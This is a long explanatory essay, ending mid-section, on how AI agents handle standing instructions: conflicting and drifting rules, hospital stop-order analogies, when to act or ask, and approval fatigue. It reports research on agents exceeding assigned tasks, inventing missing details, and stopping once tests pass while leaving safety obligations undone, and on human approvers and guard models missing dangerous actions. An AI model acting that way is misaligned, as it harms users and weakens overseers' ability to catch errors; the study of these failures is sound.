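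Following the later rule makes sense if the user has changed their mind, but the earlier rule may be more specific. Suppose the rule about Lee dates from January, and in June the user says "Forward all invoices to Dana". Lawyers recognize both principles but generally let an earlier specific rule survive a later general one. That is a reasonable default here too, because the user may have forgotten about Acme. But if Lee left the company in May, the user probably meant the June instruction to replace the old one.

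Choosing the safer outcome makes sense when one mistake would be much worse than the other, but it requires knowing which outcome is safer. A locked door keeps burglars out, but it can trap people in a fire or leave a child outside in the cold. For messages and payments, waiting is usually safer.

Asking is easiest when the user adds the second rule, because they are present and thinking about it. Palekar and colleagues note that software can detect conflicts and chains but can't determine whether the user wants them. Corno and colleagues built EUDebug, a tool that warns users as soon as they finish writing a problematic rule and lets them step through what would happen. Fifteen students used it to write 12 rules that caused five problems, and they found it useful for identifying and understanding most of the problems. The study is weak evidence that the tool prevents mistakes, because it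 had so few participants and no comparison group.

How the agent asks the question also matters. In the survey of 447 people, some participants had to add a missing rule to keep the windows closed in the rain or to keep the temperature within a limit. The table shows how many succeeded with each kind of explanation.

| What the tool told them | Temperature | Window |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 62% | 19% |
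| A rule is missing, and the situation that needs it | 73% | 50% |
| The full series of events leading to that situation | 57% | 20% |

An agent should probably ask Bob, "If you come home at 8, should I lock the door again behind you?" A warning that two rules conflict would give him too little information, and he might miss the conflict in a complete log.

### Rules from different people

The same methods work less well when the rules come from different people. Suppose one member of a household has the air conditioner run above 21 degrees and another has the heater run below 23. At 22 degrees both rules apply, so the air conditioner and heater run at the same time. If the agent follows the later rule, either person can get their way by entering their rule again. The agent can't settle this by working out what the user wanted, because the two users want different things.

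In a workplace, one person often has authority over the matter. Suppose a support manager tells the team's agent to refund every customer whose order arrives late, and the finance director tells it to get approval for refunds over $100. If the finance director is in charge of refunds, the agent should pay the small refunds and ask about the large ones, whichever instruction came first. The agent therefore has to store who gave each instruction. Two flatmates usually have equal say over the heating, so if their instructions conflict, the agent should tell them both and keep to a neutral setting until they agree.

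Some rules affect people who never gave the agent any instructions. Cobb and colleagues found that many of the rules they collected monitored "incidental users", such as family members. For example, a teenager might object to a rule that texts a parent whenever the front door opens after 10 pm, but the rule conflicts with no other rule in the system because the teenager hasn't written one.

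## How a correct rule becomes wrong over time

Unlike Bob's two door rules, which clashed from the start, the invoice instruction may work well for a year and then start causing trouble, even though nobody has edited it. Drift is the gap that grows between what a rule does and what its user wants as circumstances change.

Suppose Dana pays the office's bills, and in March the agent forwards 40 emails to Dana. The user would have wanted 38 of these firings, and the other two emails were price quotes laid out like invoices. In May, Dana moves to the sales team and Lee takes over the bills, except those of one old client whose account Dana keeps. In June the agent again forwards 40 emails to Dana, and the user would want only the five from that client to go there. A rule's precision in a given period is the share of its firings that the user would want:

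$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings the user would want}}{\text{all firings}}$$

The rule was right for 38 of 40 emails (95%) in March and 5 of 40 (12.5%) in June. Its wording hadn't changed, and the agent's log looked just as good in June, with 40 emails forwarded and no errors recorded.

The agent has to measure the rule's precision over a short period. If the rule ran for twelve months at March's level and then for one month at June's, the user would have wanted 461 of its 520 firings. An agent that used the whole history would calculate a precision of 89% and find little wrong.

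Precision also doesn't count the times the rule should have fired but didn't. If several clients switch to a billing service whose emails the agent doesn't recognize, precision can stay at 95% while more and more invoices never reach Dana.

### What changes while the wording stays the same

Dana's move made the instruction wrong because it named Dana when the user meant whoever paid the bills. "Forward it to whoever pays our bills" would still have been correct after the move, but the agent would have had to find out who that was. Rules that refer to places can become wrong in the same way. If the user moves and nobody updates the address, a rule that turns on the heating when the user gets near "home" will heat the old flat.

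The trigger can also stop matching what the user cares about. Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Whenever a customer writes that something is urgent, call me." Customers find out that the word prompts a call to the manager, and soon half of them use it. The manager still wants to hear about emergencies, but the word no longer distinguishes them from other requests.

Some rules become wrong because their purpose has been achieved. An agent that writes to an airline every Monday about a refund should stop once the money arrives. Other rules become wrong because the user's wishes change. Someone who asked for a note on every announcement by a competitor may lose interest. That can happen without any other change, so the agent can't discover it by checking facts about the world.

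Finally, a company may change a service that the rule depends on. In March 2019, IFTTT told users that it would remove its Gmail triggers at the end of the month because Google had tightened its limits on outside access to Gmail data. Rules that sent an email through Gmail kept working, but rules that started when an email arrived did not. Anyone who had set up "If I get an email labeled invoice, save the attachment" had to rebuild it another way.

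Two months later, Google announced the end of Works with Nest, a program that let other companies' products connect to Nest thermostats, cameras and smoke alarms. It first planned to close the program on 31 August 2019. After complaints, it let existing connections continue for users who didn't move to a Google account, and it closed the program in September 2023. People could use these connections to make their lights flash red when a Nest alarm detected smoke. A household that missed the announcement might not find out that this rule had stopped working until there was a fire.

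A rule at least stops completely when its trigger is withdrawn. But an agent's rule keeps running when the company replaces the model that reads the saved prompt. If the old model classified payment reminders as invoices and the new one doesn't, a rule about invoices will stop firing on reminders, without any error or any edit by the user.

The agent needs to know which of these changes has happened, because each calls for a different repair. Deleting the invoice rule would be a mistake, even though 35 of its 40 firings in June are unwanted. Lee needs those invoices, so deleting the rule would turn 35 misfires into 35 missed firings. The refund rule, however, should be deleted.

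### Living with automations

Changing an automation takes work, and people put up with a lot before they do it. For *Home Automation in the Wild* (2011), Brush, Lee and colleagues visited 14 households that already used home automation. They identified four barriers to wider use, two of which, inflexibility and poor manageability, concern what happens after installation.

The Nest thermostat was designed to spare users this work by learning a schedule from their adjustments. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with one, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. Participants liked the thermostat overall, though some developed workarounds. They found its intelligent features less useful than they had expected, partly because it couldn't infer what they intended by an adjustment. If a parent turns up the heating at 2 am for a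 sick child, for example, the adjustment looks the same as one from somebody who wants warmer nights from now on.

Both studies are more than a decade old, and neither followed households for the years it would take many rules to become outdated. They are better evidence of why people find automations hard to maintain than of how often rules go wrong.

*Trace2TAP* (2020), by some of the researchers behind AutoTap, describes a system that derives new rules from manual changes. The system reads a timed log of sensor readings and manual device operations, then generates trigger-action rules that would have performed the same operations. When a user undoes a rule's action, the system proposes a modified rule. For example, if a rule turns an office light off at six and the occupant keeps turning it back on, the modified rule might turn the light off at six only if nobody is in the room.

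The researchers installed the system in ten offices, which helped them develop a way to group and rank the proposed rules, and then evaluated the system in seven other offices. Participants often chose rules near the top of the ranking, but their priorities differed, and they sometimes picked a rule with lower precision or lower recall (the share of wanted occasions on which a rule acts). For example, a person who hates sitting in the dark may accept a lamp that is often on in an empty room. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a rule has become a bad one because its precision is falling.

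Because the system only proposes changes, the occupant can reject one wrongly based on a single unusual evening. Such a proposal would have served the parent with the sick child better than a thermostat that learned new settings without telling them.

A good moment for such a proposal is probably when the user has just undone something. In *Understanding In-Situ Programming for Smart Home Automation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) object that most tools rely on users to anticipate situations and define rules in advance, away from where the rules will run. They built a laboratory living room with 16 devices, where a hidden person helped simulate the smart home. Participants moved back and forth between asking about the devices, controlling them, editing rules and testing them. In a method the researchers call "snapshot", people set the devices as they wanted them and then saved that arrangement.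 A laboratory session is too short to show drift, but the same method would suit repairs, because somebody who has just corrected the lights has already shown the agent what the rule should have done.

### Signs that an agent can watch for

An agent usually isn't told whether a firing was wanted, so it has to look for signs. The most direct sign is a reversal, such as Dana sending an invoice back with the note "this is Lee's now". Three returned invoices in a row should be enough to make the agent suspect a change, because the chance that three firings in a row are all unwanted is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, at March's precision and 0.875³, or 67%, at June's. This doesn't hold if the reversals have a common cause, such as one client sending three quotes in a morning. Dana may also just delete the emails, in which case the agent sees no reversals.

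Ignored output is harder to interpret. If the user hasn't opened the morning news summary for six weeks, they have probably stopped wanting it. But they may also leave a nightly backup report unopened because its subject line reads "Backup complete". They still want that report, because one day the subject line may show that a backup failed.

If mail to Dana bounces, the agent can tell that the address no longer works. But Dana only changed teams and still has a mailbox, so the mail won't bounce. Many offices keep even former employees' mailboxes open. An automatic reply that reads "I no longer handle invoices, please write to Lee" would help, but the agent should treat it only as a reason to check with the user. If the agent redirected the invoices based on the reply alone, anyone who got into Dana's mailbox could have them sent anywhere.

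The agent can also compare how often a rule fires now with how often it used to. Forty invoices a month is about two per working day, or ten in a five-day week. If they arrived independently at a steady rate, the chance of a week with none would be

$$e^{-10} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}$$

so an empty week would almost certainly mean that something had broken, as it did for IFTTT's Gmail users. Bills tend to bunch at the end of the month, so a real agent should compare the week with the same week in earlier months.

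Watching for a rule to stop firing doesn't work when its trigger is rare. A rule that fires twice a year on average has a 37% chance of not firing in any given six months, so six months of silence is weak evidence that it has stopped working. A rule that flashes the lights when there is smoke may never fire in the life of the house, and the only way to know that it still would is to test it. A steady rate doesn't show that a rule is still correct either. A rule for handling invoices can fire 40 times in both March and June even if it became wrong in between.

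### Expiry dates, review dates and end conditions

An agent will miss some drift, so it helps to limit how long a drifting rule can run. An expiry date ends the rule unless the user renews it. On a review date, the agent asks whether the user still wants the rule, which keeps running in the meantime. An end condition, such as "until Dana stops handling invoices", ends the rule when a specified fact changes.

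An end condition fits the user's purpose best, but the agent must also notice when it is met, and perhaps nobody will tell it that Dana has moved. An expiry date is easy to detect, but it stops wanted rules along with unwanted ones. The Information Lens user who wrote two mail rules before a trip would probably have set them to expire on the day of return, and would have lost two rules that turned out to be worth keeping.

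Hospitals have put expiry dates on standing instructions for decades. A doctor's order for an antibiotic, for example, is a standing instruction to give a dose at each set time. The order has served its purpose once the infection is gone, and unnecessarily long courses encourage resistant bacteria. Under an automatic stop order, the instruction lapses after a fixed number of days unless a doctor renews it.

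*Effect on Duration of Antimicrobial Therapy* (Engels, Evans and McKenna, 2004) describes a 452-bed teaching hospital that had such a policy, dropped it, and brought it back in a stricter form. For four months of each period, the study measured the length of more than 5,000 courses of antibiotics and similar drugs.

| Policy | Courses longer than 8 days | Courses longer than 20 days |
|---|---|---|
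| Stop after 7 days | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| No automatic stop | 17.2% | 2.2% |
| Stop after 5 days | 15.6% | 1.4% |

Longer courses became more common when the hospital removed the limit. Surprisingly, the five-day limit did much less good than the seven-day one. Doctors received a notice one or two days before the stop, and Engels and colleagues think that on the five-day schedule the notice came before doctors felt confident enough to change the treatment. Some may have ordered a longer course to avoid another notice a few days later. The hospital was also short of pharmacists. The researchers didn't look at patients' records, so some of the long courses may have been necessary.

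If their explanation is right, asking early can be worse than asking late. A user who is asked after a week whether invoices should still go to Dana has learned nothing new, so they will say yes and may tell the agent to stop asking. Public Health Ontario's *Automatic Stop Orders* similarly warns that a doctor who doesn't know the patient may renew a drug without considering whether it is still necessary. A rule renewed this way looks as if someone has checked it.

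The larger problem is that an order can lapse while the patient still needs it. The hospital had dropped its seven-day policy because doctors weren't renewing some drugs in time, which put patients at risk of missing doses. Engels and colleagues cite another hospital where, within one year, treatment failed six times in five patients after nobody had renewed their antibiotics. The patients missed between two and seven days of treatment, and the gaps may have contributed to one death. In five of the six cases, staff had not attached the stop notice to the doctor's orders.

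*Should Automatic Stop-Order Policies be Used in Hospitals* (Lakhani and McKenna, 2008) is a debate between two pharmacists. Lakhani supports the policy, arguing that reassessment may not happen unless something forces it. McKenna, who worked at the hospital with the three policies, replies that staff there often didn't notice the warnings. The warnings also weren't part of the permanent record, so an order could disappear from the list of drugs to give without any stated reason. An agent can easily avoid that last problem. If it lets a rule lapse, it should tell the user and keep the rule where the user can restore it.

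Other hospitals had different results. *Stop in Time*, a review about newborns in intensive care, describes a policy that ended antibiotics at a preset point without warning the doctor. The babies got less of the drugs, with no increase in adverse events. The policy covered treatment in the first week of life, when the infection that doctors fear is uncommon, so most of the babies didn't need the next dose. In adults with pneumonia, default stop dates and a required reason for each prescription made no difference to the length of treatment. ContagionLive's *Mandatory Stop Dates, Indication Documentation Do Not Impact Length of Antibiotic Therapy* reports a median of 4.4 days of treatment before the change and 4.5 after it. Perhaps treatment was already too short for a stop date to reduce it much.

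Reminders may achieve less than stop orders. HCPLive's *Reminder Systems Can Reduce Catheter Associated UTIs* summarizes a review of 14 studies on urinary catheters, which staff often leave in longer than necessary. Reminders and stop orders together shortened catheter use by 2.61 days per patient. The reduction was statistically significant in the studies of stop orders but not in those of reminders, though this doesn't prove that stop orders work better. Patients in both groups needed a new catheter about equally often, so stopping seems to have done little harm here. A nurse can also put a catheter back, but can't go back and give the antibiotics that a patient missed last week.

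A standing instruction to an agent can likewise have an expiry date or a review date. An expiry date suits a rule whose absence the user will notice and can easily fix, such as a daily news summary. A review date is safer for the vaccine fridge alert, because the user would take silence from an expired alert to mean that the fridge is cold. If the user doesn't respond to the review, the alert should keep running. A rule that gives a contractor access to a folder is more dangerous if it runs too long, so the access should end unless somebody renews it.

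Someone can also check each rule shortly before it lapses. Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, studied a program in which pharmacists reviewed antibiotic orders that were about to expire. Over 13 months the pharmacists stepped in 401 times, and doctors renewed the drug in 295 of those cases. The hospital also encouraged doctors to use a separate long-term order for drugs that patients take to prevent infection. The share of presumed missed doses of one such drug fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. That is a modest improvement for a lot of work by pharmacists, but an agent can do this kind of check with little effort. Before an invoice rule expires, the agent could check whether invoices still arrive and whether Dana still deals with them. It could then ask the user a question that shows why it is asking now, such as "Dana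 has sent back the last three invoices. Should they go to Lee?"

### Acting on an instruction that is over

Even after someone decides to end an instruction, others may keep following it. When a doctor stops a drug, the clinic's computer may record this without notifying the pharmacy. *CancelRx implementation* cites a 2012 finding that pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the medicines that doctors had discontinued. About a third of these cases met the criteria for a high risk of harm.

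Hospital staff catch many such errors. *Use of an Electronic Medication Administration Record (eMAR) for Surveillance of Medication Omissions* looked at a year of missed doses of antibiotics and similar drugs. The most common reason was technical, usually that the care team had meant to stop the drug but hadn't ended the order in the computer. In those cases, the record counted a missed dose even though the patient was getting the right treatment. Software that carried out every active order would have given the drug.

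Like the pharmacy, an agent can miss a cancellation that doesn't reach the place where the instruction is stored. If the user mentions in a chat that Lee now pays the bills, a scheduled task that starts a new session each morning may never receive the message.

People sometimes carry out a finished intention even when they know it is finished. In *Whoops, I Did It Again*, Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) had 145 people judge whether strings of letters were words or rate how easily words brought an image to mind. They also had to press the Q key whenever they saw one of two target words, such as "corn" or "dancer". Later they were told that they no longer needed to press Q, and then saw the target words again. Even so, 26% of the older adults and 10% of the younger ones pressed it at least once. The error was most common when the words stood out on a colored background and the main task was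 the same as before. One older participant believed that the task was over, "but the habit had been formed". People who made the error had spent about as long reading the notice that the task was finished as people who didn't. In a related experiment in *Failing to Forget* (Scullin and Bugg, 2013), about a quarter of the participants repeated the finished action.

Habit can't fully explain why people keep following an instruction after it has been canceled, because carrying out an intention seems to make it easier to drop. *Controlling Intentions* (Bugg and Scullin, 2013) compared students who had pressed Q for four target words with students who had received the instruction but had not yet seen a target. After a firm notice in capital letters that the task was finished, none of the first group pressed Q again, but 56% of the second group did. In a second experiment, the figures were 0% and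 46%. When the experimenters canceled the instruction before the first block of trials, 40% of the students still acted on it later.

*Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reviews twenty years of such research. Early studies suggested that the mind quickly switches off a completed intention, but most later ones found that it keeps coming back. Möschl and colleagues think both can happen, depending on factors such as how noticeable the cue is and how strongly the person links it with the action.

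Language models may not share these habits, and the figures for people don't predict how often a model will make the mistake. But a model can also make it because the instruction and its cancellation may be separate pieces of text, months apart, and a memory system may retrieve only the instruction. GPT-5.2 gave needless reminders on TriggerBench even when both were in the conversation.

Xu and colleagues built a test for their smart-glasses agent that includes cases where a later event has already settled the matter, as if the user had bought the oat milk on the way home. The agent links each stored event to later events that update it. It spoke up in 4.3% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, which also included some where the need had never arisen or the user couldn't act on it yet. Without the links, the figure rose to 14.7%. The agent still found the original need just as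 often, in 81.3% of the cases that called for help. But when a later event had settled the matter, it retrieved both the need and that event only 38% of the time, down from 72%. GPT-5.4, which read the whole history without links, spoke up in 24% of the cases where it should have stayed silent.

Groff's proposed ledger of commitments handles this by marking an entry as closed once somebody has dealt with it. In 53 test cases where the commitment was settled, the ledger never moved the old notes up the search results. If it had ignored the closing marks, it would have done so in all 53. Groff supplied the correct entries, so the test shows that closing marks work, but not that an agent would know when to make them.

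Closed entries stay in the ledger. This matters because copies of standing instructions survive elsewhere. Suppose the user ends the invoice rule in July, and in October the agent is searching old mail and finds the message "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana". If the agent had deleted the rule from the ledger, it might take the message for an instruction it had failed to record. The closed entry shows that the user withdrew the rule in July.

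## Choosing between acting, holding back and asking

Suppose Dana still pays the bills, and the recruitment agency's invoice lists only "services in November". The agency has probably found the office a receptionist, but if it was looking for Dana's replacement, the user wouldn't want Dana to see the invoice. The agent can forward it, hold it back or ask the user.

To choose, the agent can estimate what each option is worth on average. Let p be the chance that the user wants the invoice forwarded, B the benefit if they do, C the harm if they don't, and k the cost of asking:

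$$\text{act: } pB - (1-p)C \qquad \text{ask: } pB - k \qquad \text{hold back: } 0$$

Asking is worth pB − k because the agent then forwards the invoice only if the user says yes, and the question takes k of the user's time whatever the answer. Suppose forwarding the invoice saves the user 10 minutes if they wanted it forwarded and loses them 100 if they didn't, and a question takes 2.

| Chance the user wants it | Act | Ask | Best choice |
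|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −89 | −1 | Hold back |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 7.5 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 7.8 | 7.8 | Act or ask |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 7.9 | Act |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit if they do, C the harm if they don't, and k the burden of asking. In this example, the agent should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.98. Above 0.98, the expected harm from acting, (1 − p)C, is less than k, so the agent should act without asking. Below 0.2, which is k/B, a yes is too unlikely to justify the interruption, so the agent should hold back. An agent that can't ask should act only if p is above C/(B + C), or about 0.91.

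The approach comes from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, whose 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz also let the values change with the situation; for example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else.

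An agent probably can't tell 0.97 from 0.99, but near the break-even point it hardly matters which option it picks. Overconfidence does more harm. If the agent believes p is 0.99 when it is really 0.90, it acts, which is worth −1, although asking would have been worth 7. If it believes p is 0.90 when it is really 0.99, it asks a needless question and loses only 1.

### When the same doubt comes back

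A standing instruction can raise the same doubt each time it applies. Suppose Acme will send ten monthly statements, and the agent isn't sure whether they count as invoices. If they don't, but the agent treats them as invoices, Dana will pay each bill twice. With the same numbers as before, and one answer that covers all ten statements, asking is worth 10pB − k and acting is worth 10(pB − (1 − p)C). The agent should now act without asking only if p is above 0.998, up from 0.98. At p = 0.99, asking is worth 97 and acting is worth 89, so the agent should ask.

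This assumes that nobody would notice the mistake. If Dana spotted the first double payment and told the agent, only one statement would be wrong, and the break-even point would return to 0.98. Asking is therefore most valuable when errors would go unnoticed.

An agent can reuse an answer only if it knows which cases the answer covers. "Yes, send it" could cover this statement, all of Acme's statements or every client's. *Conleash*, a permission system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set boundaries. People gave limited permissions of this kind 3.5 times as often with Conleash as without it. An agent could likewise ask, "Should I treat all of Acme's statements as invoices from now on?"

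The user may also be away. Suppose p is 0.95 and there is an even chance that the user answers in time. If the agent holds back when it gets no answer, asking is worth 2.75, less than the 4.5 from acting without asking. If it acts when it gets no answer, asking is worth 5. The best default is whatever the agent would do if it couldn't ask, and the agent should state that default in its question, as in "I'll forward this at 5 pm unless you tell me not to". But silence isn't consent, so the agent shouldn't act by default when the action needs the user's approval.

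Waiting for an answer can also remove the benefit of acting, since approval tomorrow is worth little if the bill is due today. Claxton and Blackwell's *Mixed-Initiative Collaborative Workflow Support for Online Tasks* describes a browser assistant, built on Horvitz's model, whose questions disappear after a few seconds if the user ignores them. This works for a user at the screen, but a user on a plane would never see the question. Their model also includes the burden on a second person, the volunteer who maintains the instructions. An agent deciding whether to ask Dana should similarly consider Dana's time. With the recruitment invoice, asking Dana would cause the harm the agent was trying to avoid.

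### Approvals without reading

The formula assumes that the user's answer is right. People who get many requests often approve them without thinking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. More worryingly, Hyrax describes a test in which Anthropic showed testers dangerous commands among ordinary ones, and the testers caught only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, which caught 89%, so it had a reason to publish this result.

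In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over those months, which would justify more approvals. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so an agent that asks may have to wait half a day.

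Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. One group approved every action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

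The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most of the decisions. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18), but when a prompt concerned one of the seven extra actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that decided on every action individually. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already been careful. Participants may have wanted some of these actions, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport. The money and mail involved also weren't their own.

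Careless approval can make asking worse than acting. If e is the share of unwanted actions that the user approves anyway, asking is worth

$$pB - (1-p)eC - k$$

At p = 0.95, acting is worth 4.5. The table shows what asking is worth at the approval rates from these studies, if we treat all the approved actions as unwanted.

| Unwanted actions the user approves | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
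| 40% (Yan, every action approved individually) | 5.5 |
| 67% (Yan, rules set in advance) | 4.2 |
| 86% (Anthropic's testers) | 3.2 |

With these penalties, if the user approves more than 78% of unwanted actions, asking is never the best option, whatever the value of p. The agent would do better to act when it is confident and hold back when it isn't.

As Claude Code users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they approve everything automatically rises from about 20% to over 40%, but they also interrupt more often, according to Anthropic findings that CFA UK reposted. Interrupting partly compensates for less careful approval, but it doesn't help with a standing instruction, because usually nobody is watching when the instruction is triggered.

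People do seem to read some requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual prompts. A plan gives users something to disagree with, but when they see only "Allow this action?", they are "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

### Whether models ask the right questions

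Language models have often failed to ask for clarification when they should. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user asking about a company's tax losses when the table has figures for two years. Models often pick one reading without mentioning the other, and prompting alone rarely fixes this. In earlier benchmarks that *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews, models asked less than they should as conversations got longer, and tended to make up missing details when using tools.

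More reasoning doesn't reliably help an agent decide when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answer to one reading of the request. The paper's method generates several possible readings, simulates the user's answer to a question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks with hidden preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of them, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

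*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when an agent should ask the user a question. The method values a question by whether the answer would change the agent's action, which matters more than how much uncertainty it removes. For example, an agent needn't ask whether Acme is still a client if Dana handles former clients' invoices too, because the invoice goes to her either way. The method also weighs the benefit of a question against the user's effort. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis.

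Newer models ask better questions, but they vary a lot. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per task and scored 31.9 points higher.

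The same team had two people compare conversations with equal numbers of questions. Unnecessary questions made a conversation tiring, while the questions' length made little difference. A question is unnecessary if the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer, such as when an agent asks a customer to confirm their only order. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by 13%, with little loss in results. That record lasted only one session, but an agent with a standing instruction would need to keep it from one trigger to the next.

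Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, so Zhang and colleagues also tried strict limits. With at most one question per task, the burden fell by 73%, but the models kept only 49% of what they gained from asking freely. With at most three, they kept 80%. A fixed limit would be risky for a standing instruction if the agent used up its questions on trivial doubts before the recruitment invoice arrived.

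### Five ways to involve the user

An agent has more options than a question at the moment of doubt.

| Method | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question at setup | Doubts that will recur | The user hasn't seen the odd cases yet |
| Question at firing | Rare cases that could do serious harm | The user may be away or not read it |
| Draft | Messages the user wants to see anyway | Nothing goes out until the user acts |
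| Reversible action with notice | Actions that are easy to undo | A mistake stands if nobody reads the notice |
| Grouped questions | Similar doubts that can wait | The earliest case waits longest |

Setup is the easiest time to ask questions, and the best time to ask what the user is trying to achieve. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and gave it back at set points. In one set of tool-use tasks with unclear goals, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases. The rate was 44% when they learned it halfway through and 40% when they never did.

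Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway through the task, but late in the task it was worse than no information (25% against 33%). According to the paper's abstract, the same is true of every kind of information, but that is too strong, because rules given late in coding tasks still helped. Some of the groups were also very small. Still, if an agent has to ask when the instruction is triggered, it should ask before it starts forwarding. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, those that asked did so about halfway through the task on average. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

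A draft lets the agent do most of the work without taking the final step. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user, which Horvitz described as "doing less" but doing it correctly. A draft also shows the user exactly what will go out, which is easier to judge than a description. But reviewing forty drafts a month would bring back most of the work the instruction was supposed to save.

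If the agent can easily undo an action, it often needn't ask. If undoing an unwanted action takes 5 minutes and prevents the other harm, acting is better than asking whenever p is above 0.6. But if the user has only an even chance of reading the notice in time, the average harm is 52.5 and the break-even point rises back to 0.96. In one of the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, users could correct the assistant after it acted. Their method then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. The other methods didn't adapt in this way.

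An agent can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it, for example by leaving an email in the outbox for an hour and telling the user it is there.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions, which do harm beyond the time they take. Gloria Mark and colleagues found in 2008 that people worked faster when interrupted but felt more stress. An agent could save four doubtful statements for Friday and ask about them together. It should group only statements it doubts for the same reason, since a message with several different requests is harder to answer.

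The group shouldn't be too large, either. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. When the agents stopped for checks at intermediate points chosen to save time, the tasks took 13.5% less time than with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. Similarly, if a user sees the invoices only at the end of the quarter, one misreading could already have affected dozens of them.

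### The cost of doing nothing

Holding back has a value of 0 because it is the baseline, but doing nothing can still cause harm. B includes any harm that acting would have prevented. For the clinic's vaccine fridge, B might be the 1,000 minutes of work needed to replace the vaccines, and C the one minute it takes to read a needless text. The agent should then send the text if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the fridge is too warm. Asking first would make no sense, because a question would interrupt the user just as much as the text.

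Software that monitors agents mostly looks for forbidden actions, so it can miss harm from something the agent failed to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studies these omissions. It uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety-critical action that an agent should have taken but didn't. In one case, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a website's login and stopped when its tests passed, but it hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login would keep working. On a set of coding tasks where the agents' programs worked, 57% of GLM-5.3's runs left an obligation unfulfilled, while 30% included a forbidden action.

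The researchers then collected 240 records of agents fixing bugs, adding features and working in a terminal. Half of the runs had ended with obligations unfulfilled, 339 in total. The researchers asked 14 models to list what was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, at 49%, and no model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with omissions. Three of the models were guard models, trained to detect unsafe behavior, and they found at most 5.6%. A small model the researchers trained on 40,000 invented examples found 57.5% and got 21.7% of the lists exactly right.

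Models also missed more obligations in runs where at least one arose early. Five of the stronger models found 25% of the obligations on average when at least one had arisen more than 16 actions before the end of the run, and 43% when all had arisen within the last four actions. An early obligation arises, for example, when an agent opens access to a folder at the start of a long job and should close it at the end.

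The lists were useful even though they were incomplete. Without advice, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B produced a program that was both working and secure in 12 of 186 coding tasks (6.5%). When it received the trained model's list on first trying to stop, the number rose to 28 (15.1%), and about as many programs worked as before. Just telling the agent at that point to check again for safety problems raised the share only to 8.1%, which suggests that it helps to tell an agent exactly what it has left undone.

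These are all coding tasks, and none involves waiting for a trigger, so the percentages don't carry over to invoices. But an agent could make the same kind of check each time it finishes carrying out the instruction. For example, if it downloaded an invoice to a shared folder to forward it and forgot to delete the copy, it should find the copy during the check.

### What to report after a firing

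A report of a firing lets the user catch a misreading before it repeats. It should say what triggered the action, how the agent read the instruction, what it did and how to undo it. For example:

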